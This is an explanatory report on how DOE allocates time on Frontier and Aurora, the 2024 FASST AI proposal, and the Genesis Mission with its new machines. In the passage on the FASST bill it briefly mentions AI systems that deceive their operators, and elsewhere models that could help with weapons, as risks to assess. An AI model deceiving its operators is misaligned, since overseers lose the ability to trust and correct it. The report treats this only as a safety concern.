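# DOE supercomputers in the FASST proposal and the Genesis Mission

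## How INCITE allocates time on DOE's largest supercomputers

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns several of the world's fastest supercomputers and lets outside scientists use them. Scientists submit proposals, for example to simulate an exploding star or train a large AI model, and the winners receive a fixed amount of computing time. Two recent plans would build a national AI effort on these machines: FASST, which DOE proposed in 2024, and the Genesis Mission, which the president launched by executive order in November 2025. Both plans start from an allocation system that is about twenty years old.

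The Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and energy policy, and it funds much of the nation's research in the physical sciences. Most of that work happens at 17 national laboratories. The government owns them all, and contractors run all but one. Two of the laboratories, Argonne, outside Chicago, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, each have a Leadership Computing Facility, a center that operates a supercomputer of the largest class for open science.

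The money comes from Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), an office within DOE's Office of Science. The Office of Science's *FY 2026 Advanced Scientific Computing Research Budget Request* describes ASCR's mission as advancing applied mathematics and computer science, including AI, and building first-of-a-kind computing and networks for the nation.

### The 2004 law and the three routes to time

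Congress gave leadership computing its legal basis in the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004. The Act defines a "Leadership System" as a computer among the most advanced in the world at solving scientific and engineering problems. It required the Secretary of Energy to set up at least one facility with such systems and authorized $165 million for high-end computing over three years. It also required that researchers in US industry, universities, national laboratories and other federal agencies get time "on a competitive, merit-reviewed basis". Congress amended the law in 2018 to add a program for exascale computers, the class that now includes Frontier and Aurora. The access rule is still in the U.S. Code section on the *Department of Energy high-end computing research and development program*.

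The Act does not mention INCITE, set anyone's share of the machines or define merit. DOE decided those matters itself, and it has changed the shares before. An early plan by the DOE Office of Science would have given INCITE at least 80% of the time on the leadership machines. Slides from the DOE Office of Science (2009) put INCITE's share at 60% to 85%, and today it is at most 60%. DOE could presumably change it again without going to Congress, as long as access stayed competitive and merit-reviewed.

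Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, a briefing for applicants from April 2026, give the current split of allocable time:

- **INCITE, up to 60%.** The name stands for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment. The program gives a small number of projects very large awards, chiefly for their likely scientific impact.
- **The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), 30%.** This time goes to projects that interest DOE itself.
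- **Director's Discretionary time, 10%.** Each center's director hands this out.

According to the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27, ALCC favors high-risk, high-payoff work tied to DOE's mission, but also work that responds to national emergencies or brings new people into leadership computing. The 2009 slides give storm surge calculations for the US Army Corps of Engineers after Hurricane Katrina as an example of emergency work. ALCC proposals also go through outside peer review, but program managers from across DOE and the leadership of ASCR make the final choice, whereas the managers of the computing centers make INCITE's selections. DOE's own priorities therefore count more directly in ALCC than in INCITE. The call gives a range of 10% to 30% for ALCC's share, so it can be smaller than the webinar's round figure.

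Director's Discretionary awards are mostly small, up to thousands of node-hours, and the centers take applications all year. (A node-hour is the use of one node, a single computer within the supercomputer, for one hour.) Researchers use this time to adapt their software to the machine and collect the performance data that an INCITE proposal needs. The directors can also use it for their center's strategic goals, which gives them some freedom to support new work before any panel has reviewed it.

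### From proposal to award

INCITE runs one competition a year. For time in 2027, it accepted new proposals from April 8 to June 15, 2026, and expected typical awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each machine. The core of a proposal is a narrative of up to 15 pages, with a table that ties the hours requested to dated milestones. Applicants have to show that the work matters and that they cannot do it anywhere else. A project made up of many small, independent jobs will usually fail the second requirement, because a less powerful machine could finish them in reasonable time.

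INCITE begins with peer review, in which panels of outside scientists, each covering one discipline, judge a proposal's scientific merit, method and team, and whether its request is reasonable. A separate data and AI panel may also review the proposal. For the 2026 awards, INCITE used 109 reviewers from around the world. Reviewers give potential impact the most weight in their rankings. Applicants cannot count on a sympathetic reviewer from their own specialty, because a proposal in fluid dynamics may compete with one on dark matter.

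Staff at the computing centers then assess whether the software can use thousands of nodes efficiently, and they expect measurements. One common test, called strong scaling, keeps the problem the same and adds nodes. Ideally, doubling the nodes would halve the running time, and the shortfall shows how much of the machine the program would waste. In a weak scaling test, the problem grows with the number of nodes, so the running time should stay the same. The software must also run well on graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic on these machines and are also used to train AI models.

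The awards committee consists of the directors of the two centers, their directors of science, other senior managers and the INCITE program manager. It starts from the panels' rankings, uses the technical assessment to check that the top projects are ready, and then decides how much time to give each one. Because applicants request more time than is available, the committee often has to work out how much it can cut a request before the science is no longer worthwhile. It considers early-career applicants separately, with 10% of the time set aside for researchers who are within ten years of their doctorate and have not led an INCITE project.

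Finally, DOE must approve every project. Berrill and colleagues give no criteria for this step. Rejected applicants can appeal clerical or procedural errors, but not the panel's scientific judgment. Awards can last up to three years, subject to an annual progress review.

### Who may apply, and for what

INCITE accepts proposals regardless of who funds the underlying research, so a team does not need a DOE grant. It is also open to researchers outside the United States, although the 2004 Act requires access only for researchers in American institutions. The project list from INCITE (2026) includes teams led from University College London, the Weizmann Institute in Israel and the University of Melbourne.

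Companies can apply too. Type One Energy, a fusion company, has 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026 to study its planned power plant, and JPMorgan Chase has a smaller award on Aurora for research on quantum algorithms. A company that wants to keep its results private must pay the full cost of the computing, and its proposal goes through the same peer review as all others. Using proprietary software or input data does not alone make a company subject to this charge. Berrill and colleagues estimate that an average award is worth several million dollars.

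The limits on data are stricter. Users of the leadership machines may not bring to them classified information, certain unclassified nuclear information, personally identifiable information, or anything about the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The machines are for open science, and these rules keep DOE's weapons work off them even though DOE is responsible for both.

### Frontier and Aurora

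Frontier, at Oak Ridge, was the world's fastest supercomputer when it debuted in May 2022. It has 9,856 nodes, each with one 64-core AMD processor, four AMD MI250X GPUs, 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and another 512 gigabytes of faster memory attached to the GPUs. Its theoretical peak is about 2 exaflops, or two billion billion calculations a second, at the double precision that most scientific simulation needs. Lower precision is usually enough for AI training, and such chips run even faster at it.

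Argonne's Aurora, built by Intel and HPE, was DOE's second exascale machine. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* gives its peak as over 2 exaflops. A materials science team from the University of Southern California has run a single simulation code on 60,000 of its GPUs. Argonne also offered time for 2026 on Polaris, an older machine with a small fraction of Aurora's power. Polaris is no longer in the program.

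### The 2026 awards

The official announcement by INCITE (2025), dated November 17, 2025, reports 75 projects chosen from 143 proposals. Berrill and colleagues also count 75 awards, but from 142 proposals, and they break the figures down by machine:

| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Requests relative to awards | Projects | Median award (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
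| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | about 2.2 times | 50 | 700,000 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | about 1.8 times | 37 | 780,000 |
| Polaris | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | about 2.8 times | 15 | 150,000 |

(Many projects use more than one machine, so the project counts add up to more than 75.)

A node-hour is an awkward unit to picture. Take the median Frontier award of 700,000 node-hours and divide it by the machine's 9,856 nodes:

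700,000 ÷ 9,856 ≈ 71 hours

So a typical winner gets the equivalent of all of Frontier for just under three days, or a tenth of it for about a month. In practice, a team spreads this time over the year in many runs.

Frontier would supply about 86 million node-hours a year if every node ran without a break. If INCITE's 37 million node-hours are 60% of the allocable time, the total allocable time is roughly 62 million node-hours. The percentages in DOE's allocation policy apply to this smaller total. The difference presumably covers maintenance, breakdowns and the time nodes sit idle while the scheduler fits very large jobs together.

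Of the 20 proposals to renew a project, 19 won time, compared with 56 of the 122 new proposals (46%). Reviewers rated 88% of all proposals as meritorious. If every winner was in that group, around 50 meritorious proposals received no time. The machines have no idle capacity, so unless DOE buys more computers, time for a new priority has to come from work that reviewers already consider good.

### AI training within INCITE

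AI projects could get time on these machines before the Genesis Mission. INCITE's call for proposals covers machine learning as well as simulation, and at least eight of the 2026 projects train or adapt foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that users can adapt to many tasks.

The most ambitious project is AuroraGPT, led by Rick Stevens of Argonne. It has 3 million node-hours on Aurora, about a tenth of INCITE's total on that machine and more than the 2.45 million awarded to a large set of supernova simulations. The team is training models on general text, computer code and scientific data, then testing them on scientific tasks. The models range from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The award renews one from an earlier round. Its summary presents the work as a pilot for the kind of general-purpose scientific model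 that DOE had in mind with FASST.

A second project's Frontier award equals the median, and it also has 100,000 node-hours on Aurora. Silvia Crivelli of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues train language models on more than 20 years of health records from the Department of Veterans Affairs. With earlier INCITE time, they built models of 1.62 billion and 13.6 billion parameters. Those models can process only 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but an average patient's history commonly exceeds 126,000. The new award is for a 100-billion-parameter model that can process much longer records. The team will use it to identify patients at high risk of suicide and to predict how frailty develops. Health records seem to conflict with the ban on personal information, though the centers can discuss special security requirements with individual projects.

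ALCC was also awarding time to AI projects. Its 2025–26 awards covered 56 projects. ALCF's *Department of Energy announces 25 projects awarded access to Argonne supercomputers* lists the 25 at Argonne, including one on cheaper pre-training of very large foundation models and another on models that work with supercomputing code.

Simulation still makes up most of the INCITE list, but many projects combine it with AI, so a precise AI share would be hard to defend. A chemistry team at Argonne, for instance, has 1.2 million node-hours on Aurora to calculate the rates of gas-phase reactions from first principles. The work is conventional simulation, but the team is doing it partly because AI models of combustion and atmospheric chemistry do not yet have enough accurate data to learn from.

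## The FASST proposal of 2024

FASST (Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology) was DOE's plan for a permanent program to build its own AI models. Until then, AI teams had competed with other users for supercomputer time. Under FASST, DOE would have converted its scientific data for AI training, bought new machines and trained about ten large models a year.

The national laboratories had been developing the idea since 2019. More than 1,300 researchers contributed to the planning, and in 2020 an advisory committee recommended a major program. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told DOE to build foundation models for science and energy and to reduce the risk that AI would help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the order provided no new money.

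Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST in Washington on May 7, 2024. He asked the audience to imagine a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. The Department of Energy (DOE) announced a roadmap on July 16 in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On September 12, DOE asked the public how it should carry out the plan.

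### What DOE would have built

The most concrete version came from Rick Stevens, the leader of AuroraGPT and one of FASST's architects. Stevens (2024), in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a presentation to DOE's computing advisory committee, proposed these targets:

| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models trained or updated | Applications in use | AI exaflops installed | Users |
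|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Stevens called this a sketch, and DOE never adopted the numbers as a budget, but they give an idea of the scale DOE's planners had in mind for each of FASST's four parts.

**AI-ready data.** DOE's particle accelerators, X-ray sources and other instruments produce huge amounts of data, mostly in formats that suit one experiment and its software. DOE would have cleaned hundreds of petabytes of this data and converted it into tokens. Stevens's target was 1,000 trillion tokens in five years, compared with about 15 trillion each for GPT-4 and Llama 3, two leading models of the time. Fusion, cosmology and nuclear reactors would each have supplied 100 trillion, and computer science only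 3 trillion. The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates the plan's advantage, since a token of sensor readings often carries less new information than a token of text. Stevens warned that slow data preparation would delay everything else.

Stevens wanted 200 AI exaflops at a few sites for training within a few years, and another 200 at about ten sites to run the finished models. These figures are for the lower precision that AI uses, at which DOE's existing exascale machines provided about 20 exaflops. The new machines would have been separate from those for general science, because Stevens did not want FASST to use up time on the leadership computers. The American Institute of Physics article *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) reports his estimate that building the models could "completely consume" both Frontier and Aurora.

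**Safe and trustworthy models.** DOE would have trained one family of models for open science and another for national security, partly on classified data. Stevens gave eleven examples, including models for particle physics, the power grid and nuclear security. A more general model would have read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and coordinated the others. The models were supposed to obey known physical laws, give reproducible results and explain their reasoning. The presentation left open how to test a model's scientific knowledge. Stevens estimated that each model would need around 100 people, and the whole program about 2,000 new staff.

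**Applications.** Other teams would then have adapted the models to hundreds or thousands of DOE tasks. A model might run a laboratory's experiments, replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation, or find a material with the properties an engineer wants. Stevens proposed starting with openly available models and replacing them with DOE's own as those improved. DOE had already done similar work with Microsoft, designing a battery material that uses 70% less lithium.

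### The Integrated Research Infrastructure

FASST also relied on the Integrated Research Infrastructure, an earlier plan to connect DOE's computers to its scientific instruments. ASCR published a blueprint for it in 2023. A fast network called ESnet already linked DOE's laboratories, but each computing center had its own accounts, software and rules, so a scientist who wanted to use an X-ray source at one laboratory and a supercomputer at another had to arrange access to each separately.

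Under the plan, an instrument could send its data straight to a supercomputer, and scientists could get the analysis back in time to adjust the experiment while it was still running, instead of discovering a mistake weeks later. The blueprint also covered research that combines data from many places, and long projects that need the same tools for years.

Such work is poorly suited to INCITE's fixed awards for very large jobs, because an experiment in progress cannot wait in a queue. The computing centers would have to keep some capacity free or interrupt other jobs, and ideally they would accept one award at several sites.

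Stevens's diagram of FASST includes the Integrated Research Infrastructure among the foundations for its models. This would have let the models draw on live experiments as well as stored data, and eventually help run the experiments. DOE was therefore linking computers and instruments before FASST, and FASST added a large program of model training to that work.

### DOE's case for the program

DOE warned in its fact sheet that parts of the government's AI capability lagged behind industry while foreign adversaries invested heavily (Dabbs, 2024, *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*). Stevens accepted that American companies led the world in commercial AI, but complained that the government spent too little on AI outside commerce and defense, and had concentrated on limiting the risks of AI rather than on using the technology.

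DOE also argued that science needed models that companies would not build. According to AIP, Stevens said that the companies were interested but "can't afford to do it". Helena Fu, who ran DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, was more careful, telling Axios that the private sector either would not or could not invest in some of the government's problems. Since the companies were spending billions on AI, it is more plausible that they had better commercial uses for their computers than that they lacked the money.

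The security argument was stronger. Testers need classified knowledge to find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, and AI companies mostly lack it. DOE has it through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and was already testing AI models under the 2023 order. Stevens added that a government hoping to regulate AI needs expertise from outside the industry. But a testing program alone would not require a dozen new models a year.

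In its request for comment, the Department of Energy (DOE) cited its supercomputers as evidence that it could carry out the proposal. It pointed to the Exascale Computing Project, the program behind the current generation of these machines, and said that DOE and its industry partners had developed critical components of the chips that power today's leading AI models.

### Objections and advice

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who had left a DOE laboratory for the AI infrastructure industry, disputed that history in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (2024), his personal response to the request. He noted that Nvidia's Tensor Cores, the circuits that make its chips so fast at AI, first appeared in an Oak Ridge supercomputer in 2018. The machine's launch announcement did not mention them, but that omission is weak evidence about who influenced the chip's design.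 Lockwood's argument about purchasing power is stronger. Four customers supplied almost half of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, and each bought more than DOE's computing programs could, so DOE could no longer expect chipmakers to design around its needs.

Lockwood's main objection was that DOE had not made clear what it meant by a foundation model. Its presentations spoke of models with trillions of parameters, but cited successes from scientific models with a few billion, which can take only hours to train. The distinction matters a great deal for the leadership computers. Meta had trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 54 days, and Lockwood estimated that the same job would take all of Frontier for at least three to six months. At three months, that comes to:

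9,856 nodes × 24 hours × 91 days ≈ 21.5 million node-hours

Six months would take about 43 million node-hours, more than the 37 million that INCITE awarded on Frontier for all of 2026. One model of this size could displace most or all of Frontier's INCITE projects for a year, and a trillion-parameter model would need at least twice as much time. This supports Stevens's case for separate computers, but it also makes FASST look more like a duplicate of what industry was already doing at larger scale.

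Lockwood suggested that DOE concentrate on small scientific models, for which its data is an advantage. DOE could pay for access to a company's large model, use it to generate training examples, and train the small models on its own computers.

Other respondents also doubted that DOE could do everything itself. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, supported FASST but called its planned scale impossible without commercial computing. It recommended using several cloud providers so that DOE would not depend on one. Some of its members could presumably benefit from this advice, but based on Stevens's numbers, DOE would need more capacity from some source.

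Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, worried more about who would benefit. It wanted DOE to make FASST's models and data public by default and to look beyond the big technology companies for partners. The advocacy group Public Knowledge backed FASST in its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) because it saw public computers and models as a counterweight to the few companies that dominate AI, and as a way for officials to learn enough to check those companies' claims.

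Openly releasing a model with extensive knowledge of chemistry or biology also carries risks. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) proposed that DOE use safety tests to decide which parts of a model to release and how strictly to check users' identities. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies worried about classified models too, telling Axios that putting them all under DOE could give an adversary a single target.

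DOE's request also raised the question of how to judge applications for computing time to train large models, which bears directly on INCITE. Lockwood wanted AI experts from outside government research to review them, because scientific reviewers might approve ideas that AI specialists already knew to be flawed. He also wanted faster decisions, even if more projects failed as a result. INCITE's annual competition is slow for AI research, where a new model can make a proposal out of date before the award begins.

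### The bill and the end of FASST

Stevens gave no cost estimate for FASST. Kaushik thought it would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. The main attempt to fund it was the *Department of Energy AI Act*, which Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 10, 2024. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate appropriations law.

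The bill required DOE to set up FASST within 180 days, with at least eight AI research centers at national laboratories and at least 500 new researchers. It also required a program to assess AI's dangers, including help with weapons and systems that deceive their operators. It defined foundation models as having at least tens of billions of parameters, which would have excluded many of the small scientific models that Lockwood favored.

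According to Utility Dive, Manchin argued that using existing laboratories would save taxpayers money and let the government move quickly. This was true of the staff and buildings, but much less true of the supercomputers, which lacked the spare capacity for a program of this size.

The Senate energy committee rewrote the bill and approved it on November 19, in its last business meeting of that Congress. The new version kept the program, the eight centers and the 500 researchers, but dropped the $2.4 billion a year and a guarantee of at least $30 million a year for each center. It also added a section on security checks for foreign visitors to the laboratories. The bill went on the Senate calendar on November 21, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act*. A House committee had approved a companion bill by voice vote in September. Neither bill became law before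 that Congress ended in January 2025.

FASST seems never to have received dedicated funding. DOE had requested $455 million for AI in fiscal year 2025, 53% more than it spent in 2023, but AIP describes this request as covering AI-related projects in general. ASCR funded some similar research from its regular budget. The September 2024 minutes of its advisory committee, ASCAC, mention new awards for foundation models, automated laboratories and energy-efficient AI.

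In December 2024, DOE reopened the comment period until February 17, 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest". DOE's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) still called FASST a proposed initiative. President Trump took office four weeks before the new deadline and revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. DOE does not appear to have formally announced an end to FASST, but a reference page by Lockwood describes it as a historic program that the Genesis Mission replaced after the Biden administration left office. The order launching the Genesis Mission came ten months after the change of administration.

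## The Genesis Mission order and the machines built for it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. It created the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up research with AI, and told DOE to build a shared system for it called the American Science and Security Platform. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's full text in the Federal Register, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The FASST bill would have authorized $12 billion, but a president cannot appropriate money, so the Genesis Mission has to rely on what DOE already owns, what Congress later provides and what companies contribute.

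### What the order requires

The Secretary of Energy is responsible for the mission within DOE and may appoint a senior political official to run it day to day. That official is Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM. The president's science adviser leads the mission across the government. About 15 agencies had joined after a year, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

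The Platform must provide six things, as far as is practicable:

1. Computing power from DOE's supercomputers and secure clouds, for simulation, for training AI models and for running them afterwards (inference).
2. AI systems for modeling and analysis, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work.
3. Computational tools, such as predictive models and software that optimizes designs.
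4. Foundation models for individual fields of science.
5. Secure access to federal, proprietary and open data, and to artificial data that DOE's computers generate.
6. Tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI runs or assists.

The order requires participating agencies to use the Platform for research on an official list of national challenges, but it does not bar other research. The think tank IFP, in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, asked DOE to clarify whether the Platform is mainly for general science or for the challenges. This matters for the leadership computers because INCITE judges proposals by their likely scientific impact and has no list of challenges.

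The Platform must meet federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside collaborators must comply with export controls and "stringent" rules on data, and DOE must set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting" of users. The order leaves the criteria to DOE, and an expert group was still working on them four months later, according to DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a presentation dated March 27. If DOE applied the same vetting to all users of Frontier and Aurora, INCITE's foreign teams could find it harder to get access. However, the order also asks the science adviser to look for opportunities to work with other countries.

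The order is subject to available appropriations. It directs DOE to "identify" the machines, storage and networks that could support the mission, including those of industry partners, but does not fund any new ones. Lockwood therefore describes the order as a redirection of existing investments and notes that the mission launched without additional funding.

### The deadlines

The order sets a series of dates but does not require DOE to publish the results, so outsiders can check only some of them.

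| Deadline | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 22, 2026 (day 90) | Identify available computing, storage and networks | A list of initial partners in March, but apparently no full inventory |
| March 24, 2026 (day 120) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data | Teams working on data standards, but apparently no published plan |
| July 22, 2026 (day 240) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Apparently none |
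| August 21, 2026 (day 270) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform | DOE has unveiled the Platform, but does not appear to have declared it operational |
| November 24, 2026 (one year) | Send the president an annual report | Apparently no public copy |

Early in 2026, Gil told FedScoop that later that year DOE would unveil a "minimum viable product", a basic but usable version. DOE had not yet decided what form the demonstration would take.

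At the first Genesis Mission Summit on July 22, a month before the deadline for a working version of the Platform, DOE announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners and the first research projects it had selected for the mission (Department of Energy, 2026). These are pledges and plans, so they are poor evidence that the Platform worked. Wilkinson counts the unveiling of the Platform among the mission's achievements in its first year. But in mid-September, four weeks after the deadline, *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025), the mission's main web page, still described the Platform as something DOE "is building".

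It is therefore unclear whether DOE met the August deadline. The order only required DOE to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability for at least one challenge, if it had the money, so a serious attempt that failed might have been enough.

The annual report is even harder to check, because it goes to the president through the science adviser and the White House budget office. DOE could have delivered it on time without anyone outside the government seeing it. Gil gave interviews for the anniversary, and Oak Ridge put out a news release on ten ways the laboratory had advanced the mission. Neither replaces the report, which must cover the Platform's operational status, how far the laboratories share their computers, and measurable scientific results.

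### The American Science Cloud and ModCon

DOE's Office of Science funds two programs that are building much of the Platform. The American Science Cloud connects DOE's computers, instruments and data, while the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) develops AI models and the software that scientists need to use them.

Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge leads development of the American Science Cloud. In this federated system, each laboratory keeps and operates its own equipment, and the cloud provides a common way to use it. DOE's March presentation shows the system in layers, with supercomputers, laboratories and commercial clouds at the bottom. Shared software above them moves data, protects sensitive work and lets the same program run on different machines. Scientists use the services on top, which include catalogs of data and models, and tools for training, inference and simulation.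 AI agents can use these services too, and DOE wants the agents to carry out long sequences of work.

Suppose a fusion researcher wants to predict when the hot gas in a reactor will become unstable. If the cloud works as designed, the researcher could find data from old experiments in one catalog and a suitable model in another, send both to a supercomputer over ESnet, and adapt the model there.

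The cloud builds on the Integrated Research Infrastructure, DOE's earlier plan to connect its computers and instruments. DOE's diagram lists "allocations" among the cloud's functions, next to authentication and access control. That could mean the cloud will only enforce awards of computing time from INCITE and other programs, or that it will eventually award time itself.

The centers that run Frontier and Aurora are two of the cloud's 17 initial infrastructure partners, which makes both machines part of this system. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes Aurora as a resource for combining simulation, AI and data analysis. The center also runs an inference service that lets researchers use large language models on its machines much as they would use a commercial cloud. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* also lists Polaris, the older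 machine no longer in INCITE, among the systems supporting the mission. Argonne does not say how much of Aurora's time goes to Genesis work.

ModCon's teams make software components that other projects can reuse. Some work on data, for example by using AI to clean it and setting common standards. Others work on agents, models that can reason about several kinds of data, evaluation, safety and security, and AI that improves itself. Another group helps laboratories and companies agree on who will own what they develop together. ModCon also works directly with research teams, so that a fusion group and a power grid group don't each have to write their own training and testing software.

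According to Lockwood, DOE's December 2025 funding package included $40 million for the American Science Cloud and $30 million for ModCon. Stevens had estimated that each FASST model would need about 100 people. On the rough assumption that one person costs $300,000 a year including overheads, ModCon's $30 million would pay for one such team for a year. With that funding, ModCon can build shared tools and help other teams, but not produce the dozen large models a year that Stevens wanted.

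### Lux, Equinox, Solstice and Discovery

DOE has named four new supercomputers in connection with the mission. It announced two of them, Lux and Discovery, on October 27, 2025, four weeks before the president signed the order.

| Machine | Laboratory | Companies | Main chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs | Running since November 2026 |
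| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | About 10,000 Nvidia B200-type GPUs | In planning in mid-2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | Nvidia B200-type GPUs | In planning in mid-2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | AMD processors | Delivery due in 2028 |

**Lux** has more than 500 nodes with eight GPUs each, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates it. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, more than half the combined total of the four GPUs in a Frontier node. The larger memory lets a large AI model fit on fewer chips, which then spend less time exchanging data.

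Lux also shares a storage system with Frontier. A team with time on both machines can run a simulation on Frontier and train a model on the results with Lux, without copying the data to another center. This is probably the most practical link so far between a leadership computer and a machine for the Genesis Mission.

In July 2026, AMD expected the first funded projects to start on Lux in October. Lux entered the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place on November 16. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live.

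**Equinox** will go into the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's existing building, and **Solstice** will go elsewhere on the Argonne campus. Lockwood gives a figure of 10,000 GPUs for both Equinox and Lux, but Oak Ridge lists fewer than half that many for the finished Lux, so the Equinox figure could change too. Amir describes Lux as the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, so apparently neither Argonne machine was in service by late November.

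**Discovery** will succeed Frontier. HPE, which built Frontier, will base Discovery on a new design, the Cray GX5000, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). AMD describes Discovery as an exascale machine for both simulation and AI, so it would continue Frontier's work as well as serve the Genesis Mission.

HPE is also building two Nvidia-powered machines, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos National Laboratory for the nuclear weapons program. DOE expects to deploy them fully in 2027 and 2028.

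### Why AI speeds look so high

Lux is much slower than Frontier for most simulations, even though its ratings for AI work are at least ten times Frontier's theoretical peak of about 2 exaflops. Oak Ridge rates Lux at 20 exaflops for AI training and 40 for inference.

The difference is precision. Frontier's figure is for double precision, in which each number takes up 64 bits and has about 16 significant digits. Lux's training figure uses 8 bits, enough for only 256 different values, and its inference figure uses 4 bits, enough for 16. Arithmetic on such short numbers needs less circuitry and moves less data, so a chip can do far more of it per second. Lux's own peak in double precision is 317 petaflops, or 0.317 exaflops:

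20 exaflops ÷ 0.317 exaflops ≈ 63

The machine is 63 times as fast by one measure as by the other. AI can use short numbers because training consists of many small corrections, and later steps can make up for earlier rounding errors. In a simulation of the weather or an exploding star, each step starts from the result of the last, so small errors can grow until they ruin the answer.

The TOP500 ranking avoids this problem by having every machine solve a large set of equations in double precision. Lux reached 0.221 exaflops on this test. Frontier has reached 1.353 exaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2024), so it is about six times as fast.

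Aurora's measured speed depends heavily on the test used. StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025) reports 1.012 exaflops for Aurora on the standard test and 11.6 exaflops on a version that does much of the work in lower precision.

### Who pays, and who keeps the capacity

DOE buys the leadership computers itself, and no company has a reserved share of their time. But AMD invested in Lux alongside DOE, and only half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for paid use. AMD will use some of this time to develop and test its own products, and will offer some to other companies and public bodies, which buy node-hours at DOE's rate for its user facilities. The government got a large AI machine sooner and presumably for less money, but DOE selects the research for only half of its capacity.

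*AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) describes Lux and Discovery as parts of a $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE. Neither side appears to have published how much each is paying or how much of the total is for Lux. DOE also does not appear to have announced a company share of Discovery. Reserving half of Discovery, as on Lux, would be a much bigger change for open science because Discovery replaces a leadership computer.

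Even less is public about Equinox and Solstice. Argonne calls them public-private partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle, but does not say what they cost or how the capacity will be divided. The companies might keep a share of it, as AMD did, but DOE has not published the terms.

### How the plan compares with FASST

The Genesis Mission includes most of what DOE had proposed in FASST, but with fewer fixed targets and a larger role for companies and other agencies.

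| | FASST | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Convert hundreds of petabytes of DOE data for AI training | Choose initial data, then plan to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| Computing | New AI machines, separate from those for general science | Existing DOE machines and clouds, plus new machines built with companies |
| Models | About ten large models a year, for open science and national security | Foundation models for each field, with no set number |
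| Applications | Hundreds or thousands of DOE tasks | A national list of at least 20 challenges, plus AI agents and robotic laboratories |
| Safety | One of the program's main aims | No provision in the order, but a team within ModCon |

Preparing data remains a bottleneck, as Stevens had feared. A year into the Genesis Mission, Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

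The new machines are also behind Stevens's schedule. He wanted 20 AI exaflops in fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. Lux provides about that much at 8-bit precision, but it arrived several weeks after the fiscal year ended, and the mission gets only half of its capacity. His target for 2027 was 100 exaflops, so the mission would need Equinox or Solstice soon to come close. Until then, AI projects that need more than half of Lux will have to turn to industry partners or to machines like Frontier and Aurora, which Stevens had wanted to protect from this demand.

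In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which aims to produce scientific foundation models that anyone can download, and invited companies and universities to contribute. The initiative moves DOE's approach to models closer to what Mozilla and others asked for in 2024.

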